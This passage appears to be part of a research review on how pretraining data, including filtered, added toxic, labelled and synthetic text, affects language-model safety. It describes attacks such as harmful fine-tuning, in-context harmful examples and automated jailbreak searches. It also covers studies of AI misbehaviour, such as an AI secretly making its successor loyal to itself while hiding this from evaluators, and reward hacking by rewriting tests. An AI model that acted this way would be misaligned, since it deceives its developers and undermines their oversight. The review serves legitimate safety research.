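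O'Brien and colleagues noted the contrast with *Safety Pretraining*, in which removing harmful text made a model less safe. An experiment that added text from 4chan also suggested that exposure to bad text can help. They hypothesize that filtering works on knowledge but not on what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Specialist facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so a model that has not seen those documents cannot easily work out the facts. A propensity needs no precise knowledge and can develop from almost any text.

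For example, a model that has never seen a guide to romance scams can learn flattery from love letters, invented emergencies from novels and requests for money from charity appeals. It only has to combine them to write a passable scam. Removing the guides may make the model less likely to do this unprompted, but will hardly remove its ability to do so.

The researchers tested their hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. In one attack, they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 examples of harmful requests being fulfilled. In another, they put several such examples at the start of the prompt. The filtered model resisted the fine-tuning only slightly better and was considerably more vulnerable to the examples in the prompt. By contrast, a post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's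 internal processing of harmful text, protected both models well.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from a single pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending them to large ones. The measure, whether a model fulfils harmful requests, also depends partly on the model's tendency to follow instructions. Models learn this tendency mostly from ordinary helpful conversations in post-training, so filtering harmful web text would not remove it.

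The hypothesis must also fit Longpre and colleagues' results, in which the strictest filter cut toxic generation by half. The two findings are compatible if filtering makes a model produce toxic text less often on its own but leaves it able to do so under pressure. That frequency is closer to what "disposition" means, and filtering reduced it substantially, though the reduction may not last through further training or hold up against a determined user.

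Knowledge can also survive filtering if the remaining text implies it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial world of invented drugs, each with a safe or an unsafe effect. They counted a statement as harmful only if it started from an unsafe effect and named a drug that causes it. They treated warnings that a particular drug has an unsafe effect as legitimate, because patients need them. They then trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on different versions of the text.

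A model trained without any harmful statements could still give harmful answers, because it had learned from warnings which drugs were dangerous and from statements about safe effects how to work backwards from an effect to a drug. When the researchers forced the first word of its answer, it gave harmful answers to 30.6% of harmful requests, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so for 43.2%. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings produced higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Only removing every mention of an unsafe effect brought both rates close to zero, but this also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

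O'Brien and colleagues' filter was presumably broad enough to remove much of the text that a model could have used to infer the missing facts. Because real subjects overlap far more than invented drugs do, it is hard to know in advance how broad a filter has to be.

### Recognising and refusing material that was removed

If a model has never learned about a dangerous subject, it might also fail to recognise questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) investigated this using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. It compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. In one version of the second method, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a marker replaced each medical token.

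Removing tokens was more precise than removing documents because it left the rest of each page intact. It also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the model with the tokens replaced using about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It needed about 1/30 of the computing power to match the model trained on filtered documents.

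The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to identify medical tokens. The probe worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

They also trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with the tokens replaced refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

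This appears to contradict the finding that toxicity filters weaken recognition. Rathi and Radford attribute the different results to a difference between the two tasks. A model that has had almost no training on medical terms can refuse medical questions by separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This does not work for toxicity, because toxic text mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text. For example, the message "I can't wait to meet you, but customs is holding my tools" contains no unfamiliar words, and a model must have trained on some examples of deception to recognize what is wrong with it.

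Another test supports this explanation. Rathi and Radford used probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The probes did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, as expected if the filtered models mainly represent both subjects as unfamiliar. Such a model could refuse all medical questions but would have trouble refusing only the dangerous ones.

Labelling toxic and deceitful text may preserve a model's ability to recognise it better than removing the text does. Li and colleagues tried labelling on real web text with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They divided the text into short segments and added a label after each one, stating whether it was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it contained. The model trained this way identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that had learned to give such labels only in post-training.

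The labels also changed the model's behaviour. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the labelled model fulfilled 7% of harmful requests when the developer controlled the fine-tuning, mixed in some of the original safety examples and prompted the model to give a verdict before answering. Without those measures, it fulfilled 79.5%.

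## Experiments that add toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added text from 4chan to a pretraining corpus. The resulting models were more toxic than models trained on web text alone, but less toxic when both groups received the same steering or preference fine-tuning. The idea came from earlier evidence that safety training bypasses a model's mechanisms for toxic text without removing them. If those mechanisms remain anyway, a model that represents toxicity more clearly might be easier to control.

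### Why rare concepts may overlap with others

As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations. A list of M numbers is a point in M-dimensional space, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. A network can give M concepts perpendicular directions, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. Language models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites demonstrations of it in toy networks.

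Steering is imprecise when the directions for two concepts overlap. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medicine have a cosine of 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Shifting the activations one unit away from toxicity then also shifts them 0.8 units away from medicine, which may make the model worse at writing about illness.

Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other concept:

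$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. They use the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as identical ones do.

When there are more concepts (N) than dimensions (M), the most entangled concept cannot fall below a certain value:

$$\max_i E_i \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

If 12 concepts are represented as directions in 4 dimensions, the squared cosines of all pairings, including each direction with itself, must add up to at least 12²/4 = 36. The 12 self-pairings contribute 1 each, so the other 132 must contribute at least 24, an average of at least 0.182. The square root of 0.182 is 0.43.

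A network reaches this minimum only if it spreads the directions evenly. It can instead keep one concept well apart from the rest by crowding the others together. Li and colleagues suspected that concepts with little training data end up crowded.

They tested this with tiny networks with only 4 dimensions. Three generators produced the training data. Each cycled through the same four symbols by its own rule, giving 12 distinct sequences to serve as concepts. One generator supplied less data than the others. The researchers varied how much less, and trained ten networks on each dataset. As the rare generator supplied more data, the entanglement of its sequences dropped sharply towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

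It is uncertain how well this applies to real language models, which have far more room to represent concepts separately. As the number of concepts grows, the minimum overlap that geometry allows approaches 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. For the model in the main experiment, which has 1,024 dimensions, this is only about 0.03. However, the overlap in trained networks can be well above the minimum, as it was in the toy networks.

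### Adding 4chan to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%, and trained two models at each percentage. Because every model was trained on the same amount of C4, lost web text cannot explain the results, as it can in many filtering experiments.

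Adding 4chan posts had little effect on the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects where guessing scores 25%, models trained for the same number of tokens scored 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%.

When the researchers asked the models whether ToxiGen's statements about minority groups were toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text in the training data. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing it.

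Li and colleagues also looked for toxicity in the models' activations. They trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had rated. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the model trained on C4 alone (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 25% model also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters for steering because the method uses only the best heads. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the 25% model.

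None of this measures entanglement in the large models, because that would require a list of the other concepts and their directions. A more accurate probe is consistent with lower entanglement but does not prove it.

### Toxicity before and after treatment

Li and colleagues steered a model by shifting the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity as it generated text, at one of three strengths. They also tried an instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and preference fine-tuning. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100.

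Each table cell gives the result for the model trained on C4 alone, then for the model trained on a mix with 10% 4chan data. The last column shows the average loss on OpenWebText (lower is better).

| Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
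| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

In the first row, the model trained on more abuse writes more of it, as one would expect from the parity objection. After every treatment, the 4chan model was the less toxic of the two. Weak steering lowered its toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts from 49.5 to 16.3, while the C4 model's score fell only from 41.4 to 36.3.

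When 4chan made up more than about 10% of the data, steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered C4 model. After preference fine-tuning, toxicity on ToxiGen prompts was lowest at 15% 4chan (26.9) and rose to 29.3 at 20%. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the right share by experiment, and do not offer 10% as a general rule.

Without steering, the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two, and anyone with a copy can run it that way. The method is therefore better suited to companies that keep control of their models than to companies that release them for download.

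### How well the result holds up

Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity to 2.6 but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity. A fairer comparison uses settings where the two models have similar loss. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

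The ToxiGen result may overstate how well the method works. If the steering directions came from the probes trained on ToxiGen, as the set-up suggests, they would likely work best on ToxiGen prompts.

The preference fine-tuning result avoids both problems. The two models had almost the same loss, nobody chose a steering direction, and the 4chan model was still less than half as toxic as the C4 model on RealToxicityPrompts. But this fine-tuning hardly changed the C4 model, which suggests that it was mild. More thorough training might bring both models close to zero toxicity, with little difference between them. The gap after supervised fine-tuning, about two points, is small enough to be chance, given only two pretraining runs per mixture.

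The C4 model's training data also contained toxic text. Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of C4's pages toxic, although Li and colleagues call it completely clean. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), removing every C4 document with a toxicity score above 0.2 cut the corpus by about 15%. The experiment therefore compares a little toxic text with a lot of it, and cannot show what happens when there is none.

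A more serious problem is that 4chan differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity. Its posts are short and full of the site's own slang. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside the intended concept. Perhaps the model learned to represent "text from 4chan" clearly, and the treatments worked by moving it away from that style. Li and colleagues did not train another model with the same amount of harmless forum chat added, or with abuse scattered across ordinary web pages, though either would help to separate the effect of toxicity from that of style.

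The steering results come from base models. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a study of steering for honesty, reports that post-training can make a model much harder to steer. The steering score for the version of Olmo 3 trained for chat and safety fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 at the end of post-training. The score for the version trained on reasoning problems rose from 4.2 to 6.4. The advantage of a clear toxicity direction might therefore survive some kinds of post-training but not others.

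Li and colleagues also attacked their models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 82% for the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. That gap between the two models is only 15 requests and could be chance. A model may also fail at harmful tasks because its writing has deteriorated.

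No one appears to have published a direct replication with a larger model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites the result but tests other kinds of bad data, including web pages with their words in random order. Adding these pages hurt a 15-million-parameter model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without, except at the largest dose. If toxic text behaves similarly, the best share of it would depend on model size, and the 10% found for a one-billion-parameter model would be a poor guide for a large one.

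### Keeping toxic text and labelling it

Two earlier methods also kept toxic text in the corpus, but told the model which text was toxic. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple formula that helps to explain why this works. Let c be the text so far, x the next token, and f the kind of text it belongs to, here toxic or non-toxic. An ordinary model has to guess f from the context:

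$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_f p(x\mid c,f)\,p(f\mid c)$$

Suppose an insult has a 30% chance of coming next in toxic text and a 1% chance in non-toxic text. After a rude opening, the model might assign a 70% probability to the text being toxic. The chance of an insult is then 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 21%. If a label marks the text as non-toxic, the chance is 1%, however rude the opening was. Real models follow labels less reliably.

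*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. The researchers scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on its score. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. As in Longpre and colleagues' filtering experiments, the same classifier scored both the training text and the output.

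The labelled model also roughly matched the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. Filtering was competitive at reducing unwanted text, but on two of the study's three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method did.

Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the markers partway through training, after ordinary models had completed 50% or 90% of it. Both ended up more toxic than the model trained with markers from the start. The researchers then had another language model write prompts designed to provoke offensive replies and improve them over ten rounds. Models trained with markers remained up to ten times less toxic than ordinary ones, but their toxicity kept rising from round to round.

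Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used larger models and labels in plain English. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective; 4.1% scored 0.5 or more. They labelled 90% of these with sentences such as "This is a toxic post", and labelled 90% of the samples scoring below 0.1 as non-toxic or respectable. They left all other samples unlabelled. A variant used numerical labels such as "toxicity: 0.1".

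When a model trained on labelled text was given a non-toxic label before each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, its chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 61% lower than an ordinary model's. Replacing the toxic samples in the training data with non-toxic ones lowered the chance by 17%. For models with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%. Most of the gain from labelling depended on the label in the prompt, since the reduction was about 54 percentage points smaller without it. Training with labels therefore seems to have done little to reduce how often the model writes toxic text by default. It mainly let users control toxicity through the prompt, and Prabhumoye and colleagues note that a toxic label would make the model produce toxic text.

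Their detection results count against the view that a model must train on toxic text to detect it. Models trained with the toxic samples replaced were 2.5% better than ordinary models at detecting offensive posts, and the labelled models were 1.3% better. When the researchers removed toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8% worse, so lost text may explain part of the damage that other filtering experiments found. But the replacement corpus still contained everything that scored below 0.5, so the models could learn from plenty of milder hostility.

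Li and colleagues tried both kinds of label on their own models, with mixed success. The plain-English labels lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Prabhumoye and colleagues had reported a much larger effect on RealToxicityPrompts, but they used a different corpus and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

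### What became of the labels

Developers adopted the idea early. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google put control markers in a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, with good results for toxicity. The label doesn't have to mention toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents with their web addresses attached. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made these models write less toxic text, and the effect was larger than in a model trained without addresses. The warning tags that Maini and colleagues used in *Safety Pretraining* are a similar kind of label.

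Two 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the idea to fine-tuning. In the one subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", every training example includes an added instruction to show the unwanted trait. This likely works because the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The other paper applies the method to programming solutions written only to pass particular tests. The instruction to cheat in this way appears in the training prompts but not in users' later prompts.

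When the label for a trait is in plain English, any user can type the same words and bring the trait back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) aims to prevent this by training a new token to stand for the trait, using that token as the label, and deleting it from the model before release.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, used a special marker for dangerous knowledge in biology. They continued the pretraining of existing models with the marker in front of hazardous sentences, then fine-tuned the models to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker came first. The company running the model never inserts the marker for the public. Typing the marker did not help an attacker, as the refusal rate was 88.8% with the typed marker and 86.3% without it.

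For a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on general and neighbouring subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained only to refuse scored 1.9% on the hazardous questions but only 47.9% on the others, because it refused many harmless questions.

Lee and colleagues then varied the share of correct answers after the marker from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs). This result supports Li and colleagues' general idea in a different field and in larger models. It also suggests that exposure to hazardous knowledge can help a model refuse more selectively, even if removing that knowledge is the safer choice for a model that anyone can download.

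Castillo and colleagues used 844 labels instead of two, covering many topics and styles. Their 3-billion-parameter model reads the labels through a separate channel, which the text cannot alter. When another model wrote prompts designed to cancel the steering, the steering kept 92% of its effect, compared with 26% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was steered by an instruction in the prompt. Attacks that changed the model's internals directly still worked about as well as they did on other steered models. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling a corpus large enough to use only once would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself.

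### Whether this extends to polite manipulation

Li and colleagues studied only toxicity as Perspective defines it, and they leave open whether other unwanted traits behave the same way. Some of the later evidence is encouraging. Harmful and harmless text overlap in biology too. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 43% of ordinary questions about viruses had activations in the region that contained 90% of the hazardous questions. Training with answers as well as refusals evidently helped the model distinguish the two. It refused 33 of the 166 ordinary questions, compared with 97 for the model trained only to refuse.

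Manipulation is likely to be harder to separate from harmless text. Much of the overlap between abuse and medicine may be accidental, and a model with more data can learn to tell them apart. But a romance scammer copies the way a loving partner writes, so some of the overlap is inherent to manipulation. Steering a model away from manipulation might therefore make it colder as well as more honest.

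Manipulation is also harder to study in practice than toxicity, because researchers have no easy way to detect it and no source like 4chan to add to a corpus in measured amounts.

An experiment could use complete scam conversations, including the request for money and the victim's discovery of the scam, and an equal amount of honest courtship conversations. One set of models would train on whole conversations, and another would train on the same number of tokens from only the opening weeks, when the two kinds of message look most alike. If Li and colleagues are right that a clear representation makes a trait easier to control, the models trained on whole conversations should be easier to steer away from deceit without losing warmth.

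## Equal doses of harmful and good text compared

Adding 4chan posts to a corpus shows the effect of harmful text, but the parity objection is about both harmful and good text. To test it, researchers have to train one copy of a model on harmful text and another on the same amount of good text, then compare both with the original model. Few have done this, and the results of the two closest attempts suggest opposite conclusions.

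Percentages are a poor unit for the comparison, because a rate of 5% has plenty of room to rise and almost none to fall. Log-odds partly correct for this. The log-odds of a rate p are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, a rise in the rate of bad behaviour from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, and so does a rise from 50% to 67%. Text that doubles the odds of bad behaviour and text that halves them have effects of the same size in opposite directions.

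### Toxic and clean documents

Gehman and colleagues made such a comparison in 2020, while looking for ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. They continued pretraining one copy of the 124-million-parameter version on roughly the most toxic 2% of documents in OpenWebText, and another copy on roughly the least toxic 2%. The toxic set had 151,913 documents with an average toxicity score of 0.59, and the clean set had 151,915 with an average of 0.02.

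The first row of the table shows how often each model wrote at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. The second row shows the corresponding share of single passages that were toxic, calculated from the first row using 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ as before.

| Test | GPT-2 | After toxic documents | After clean documents | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt, 25 attempts | 33% | 93% | 9% | +3.3 / −1.6 |
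| No prompt, single passage | 1.6% | 10.1% | 0.4% | +1.9 / −1.5 |
| Non-toxic opening, 25 attempts | 48% | 77% | 23% | +1.3 / −1.1 |
| Toxic opening, 25 attempts | 88% | 96% | 59% | +1.2 / −1.6 |

The experiment is weak evidence that models learn more from toxic text than from clean text. Toxic text appears to have twice the effect in the first row, but most of that difference comes from counting 25 attempts together. For single passages, the toxic documents multiplied the rate by about six and the clean ones divided it by about four. When the models had an opening to continue, the two kinds of documents had nearly equal effects after non-toxic openings, and the clean documents had the larger effect after toxic openings.

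Matching the sets by number of documents may also have left the toxic set with more text, because toxic documents are longer than average in C4 and may be in OpenWebText too. Neither set damaged the model much in other ways. Perplexity on a sample of web text rose from 18.0 to 18.5 after training on the toxic documents and to 18.6 after training on the clean ones.

The clean documents only needed a very low toxicity score from Perspective, so they could include match reports and product manuals, and GPT-2 had already trained on plenty of such text. The experiment therefore compares abuse with ordinary prose. It doesn't test how training on 150,000 documents about apologising, keeping promises or returning lost wallets would have changed the model.

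The model trained further on clean documents still wrote something toxic after 59% of the toxic openings. Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples stand out more to a model and are therefore harder to unlearn. A simpler possibility is that 150,000 documents are too few to outweigh the 8 million in the original corpus.

### Documents about AIs that behave badly or well

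*Alignment Pretraining* compares harmful and good text on a much larger scale, but the text is about AI systems rather than toxic web text in general. People write a lot about machines that deceive their makers or seize power. The researchers wanted to know whether a model trained on such text and then told it is an AI would behave like the machines described.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 test questions based on essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers a good and a harmful action. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals, or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators.

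For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the harmful action, and about 2,800 in which it chooses the good one. The documents imitate news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The other 1,503 questions, drawn from the textbook, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new questions.

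The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with longer and better documents. They added the bad documents to one model's data throughout training and the good documents to another's, in each case as about 1% of the tokens. Other models received the added documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of them from these documents. These models trained on 500 million tokens of added documents, less than a tenth as many as the models that received them throughout.

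The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. After post-training, the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| None, and text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
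| Bad, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad, in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Bad, at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Good, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good, in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Good, at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Before post-training, the bad documents included throughout training raised the rate of harmful choices on matched questions from 45% to 51%, while the good ones lowered it to 9%. These are changes of +0.24 and −2.1 in log-odds. On held-out questions, the bad documents had almost no effect, while the good ones lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

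This comparison probably understates what bad examples can do. In the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model whose training text included bad documents throughout became much less likely to choose harmful actions, although the share of those documents had not changed. The researchers have no explanation. They had the resources for only one training run per condition, so the drop may be an accident of that run.

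In the late versions, the bad documents had a clear effect on both sets of questions. On the matched questions, they raised the log-odds by 0.9 when added in midtraining and by 1.2 when added at the end. The good documents lowered the log-odds by 2.5 and 4.5, so their effect was still roughly three times as large.

The timing of the documents evidently mattered more than their number. Harmful web text is spread throughout pretraining, so it may influence a model less than the same amount would in the final stage.

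### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same supervised and preference fine-tuning. Afterwards, the model that had received bad documents throughout chose the harmful action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without added documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct, as 4chan text did in Li and colleagues' steering experiments.

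The late versions count against this explanation. They had also trained on hundreds of millions of tokens about badly behaved AIs, yet they ended at about 42%, nine percentage points above the model without added documents. Perhaps the benefit requires longer exposure, or more ordinary training afterwards. But the model that supposedly benefited is the one that had behaved oddly in midtraining, and nobody has repeated the run.

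Post-training weakened the effects of late good documents and late bad ones by about the same amount, 55% to 70% in log-odds. Harmful choices became more common in the models with late good documents, rising from 0.9% to 9.4% in one case. The researchers attribute such increases to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests and had little to do with an AI seeking power.

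The differences between the models also remained after further training on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. In *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, mathematics training weakened the models' refusals. A preference between two described actions may be more stable than a tendency to refuse, or the multiple-choice format may have preserved the preference.

The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

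### Why the two experiments disagree

In both experiments, the rarer kind of text had the larger effect in the main comparison. GPT-2's corpus consisted mostly of non-toxic documents, so adding more had little effect. In text about AI, the researchers describe natural examples of well-behaved AIs as rare. The web's existing text about AI already seemed to push models towards harmful choices, since filtering it out lowered the rate of such choices from 45% to 31%. Adding another 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples raised the rate by only six points.

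This is expected from pretraining, because a model that already predicts a text well has a small loss on it and changes little when it trains on more text like it. If this is the main reason for the disagreement, how strongly harmful text affects a model compared with good text depends on what the corpus already contains.

The tests also measure different things. One insult is enough to make a 20-token passage toxic, and abusive documents supply the words directly. Clean documents don't teach the model what to do instead. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the good documents often show an AI considering the harmful action, rejecting it and explaining why, which is the same choice the model faces in the test.

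The two starting rates also leave different amounts of room for change. Without a prompt, only 1.6% of GPT-2's passages were toxic, so the clean documents could reduce the rate only slightly in absolute terms. The larger model began at 45%, where a change in either direction is easy to see. Log-odds reduce this problem but don't remove it, because eliminating a model's last few toxic passages may be harder than shifting a rate that starts near 50%.

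The synthetic documents also resembled the test far more closely than Gehman and colleagues' clean documents did. This helps explain why the good documents had such a large effect, but not why they had a larger effect than the bad ones, since both kinds matched the questions equally well. The researchers also rewrote old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the hero a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories supplied 881 million tokens, more than the targeted documents did in midtraining, but reduced harmful choices much less.

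The stories' failure makes it hard to draw conclusions about ordinary prosocial text on the web, much of which is closer to *Huckleberry Finn* than to an article explaining how an AI should treat its successor. The moral education articles in *Safety Pretraining* did lower compliance with harmful requests, but they too discussed the kinds of behaviour that the test covered. In personality tests, the targeted documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy before post-training but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness.

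The multiple-choice format also makes the results harder to interpret. Each question appeared with its two options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The model without added documents had the strongest bias of this kind, so its 45% may partly reflect the order of the options rather than their content. Either set of documents could give such a model a rule for answering.

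The questions also make the harmful option easy to recognize. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A low score shows that a model answers as a well-behaved AI would when asked to choose. Choosing this way is closer to a disposition than only recognizing the harmful option, but it doesn't show what the model would do in the middle of a long task with no list of options.

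### Other paired experiments

If rarity matters, harmful text should have a larger effect than good text on a model that seldom misbehaves. An Anthropic experiment fits this prediction. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by rewriting the test that checks its code. One set of training documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never did it. Neither set included examples of reward hacking.

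In one of the most capable models, the harmful documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the good ones lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the harmful documents and fell to 2.9% with the good ones. In log-odds, the harmful documents had about twice the effect of the good ones. They also contained more text, 150 million tokens compared with 92 million, but most of the change occurred within the first 59 million. The pattern was less regular in other models, and in one the harmful documents did not increase reward hacking.

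The good documents also had an unwanted effect. In the first of these models, the share of responses with private reasoning about how to obtain reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the harmful documents, and to 2.2% after training on the good ones. Some of the good documents stated that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward, so they too drew attention to reward. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour (deception and tampering with tests) and left only weak traces of the other effects.

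*Social Priors* has the most carefully matched texts. Its team started from 1,625 real uses of AI assistants and produced versions of each document that differ only in people's motives. For example, researchers in one version of a policy brief use literature reviews to make findings accessible to the public, while those in another use them to mislead funders and disadvantage rivals. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 11 million words of each kind.

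The model trained on antisocial documents attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for both the original model and the one trained on prosocial documents. The researchers also had five AI agents share a simulated lake, where each had to limit its catch so that the fish could recover. Groups of original models maintained the fish stock for all 12 months. When an antisocial model replaced one member, none of 15 groups managed this, compared with 14 of 15 when the replacement was prosocial.

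These results may exaggerate how much more powerful antisocial text is, because the original model had almost no room to improve. It already trusted harmless requests and preserved the lake. Olmo 3.1 had room to move in both directions in a trust game, where the original model sent a stranger an average of $2.30 out of $10. It sent $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training, so the two kinds of text changed its behavior by almost the same amount.

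The same game shows why the two trained copies need to be compared with the original model as well as with each other. With Qwen, the antisocial copy sent strangers less money than the prosocial copy did, but slightly more than the original. Comparing only the two copies would have suggested that antisocial text makes a model less generous. In the fishing simulation, groups made up entirely of prosocial copies reached the twelfth month in only 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original. Fine-tuning on any large set of synthetic documents may have side effects unrelated to their moral content.

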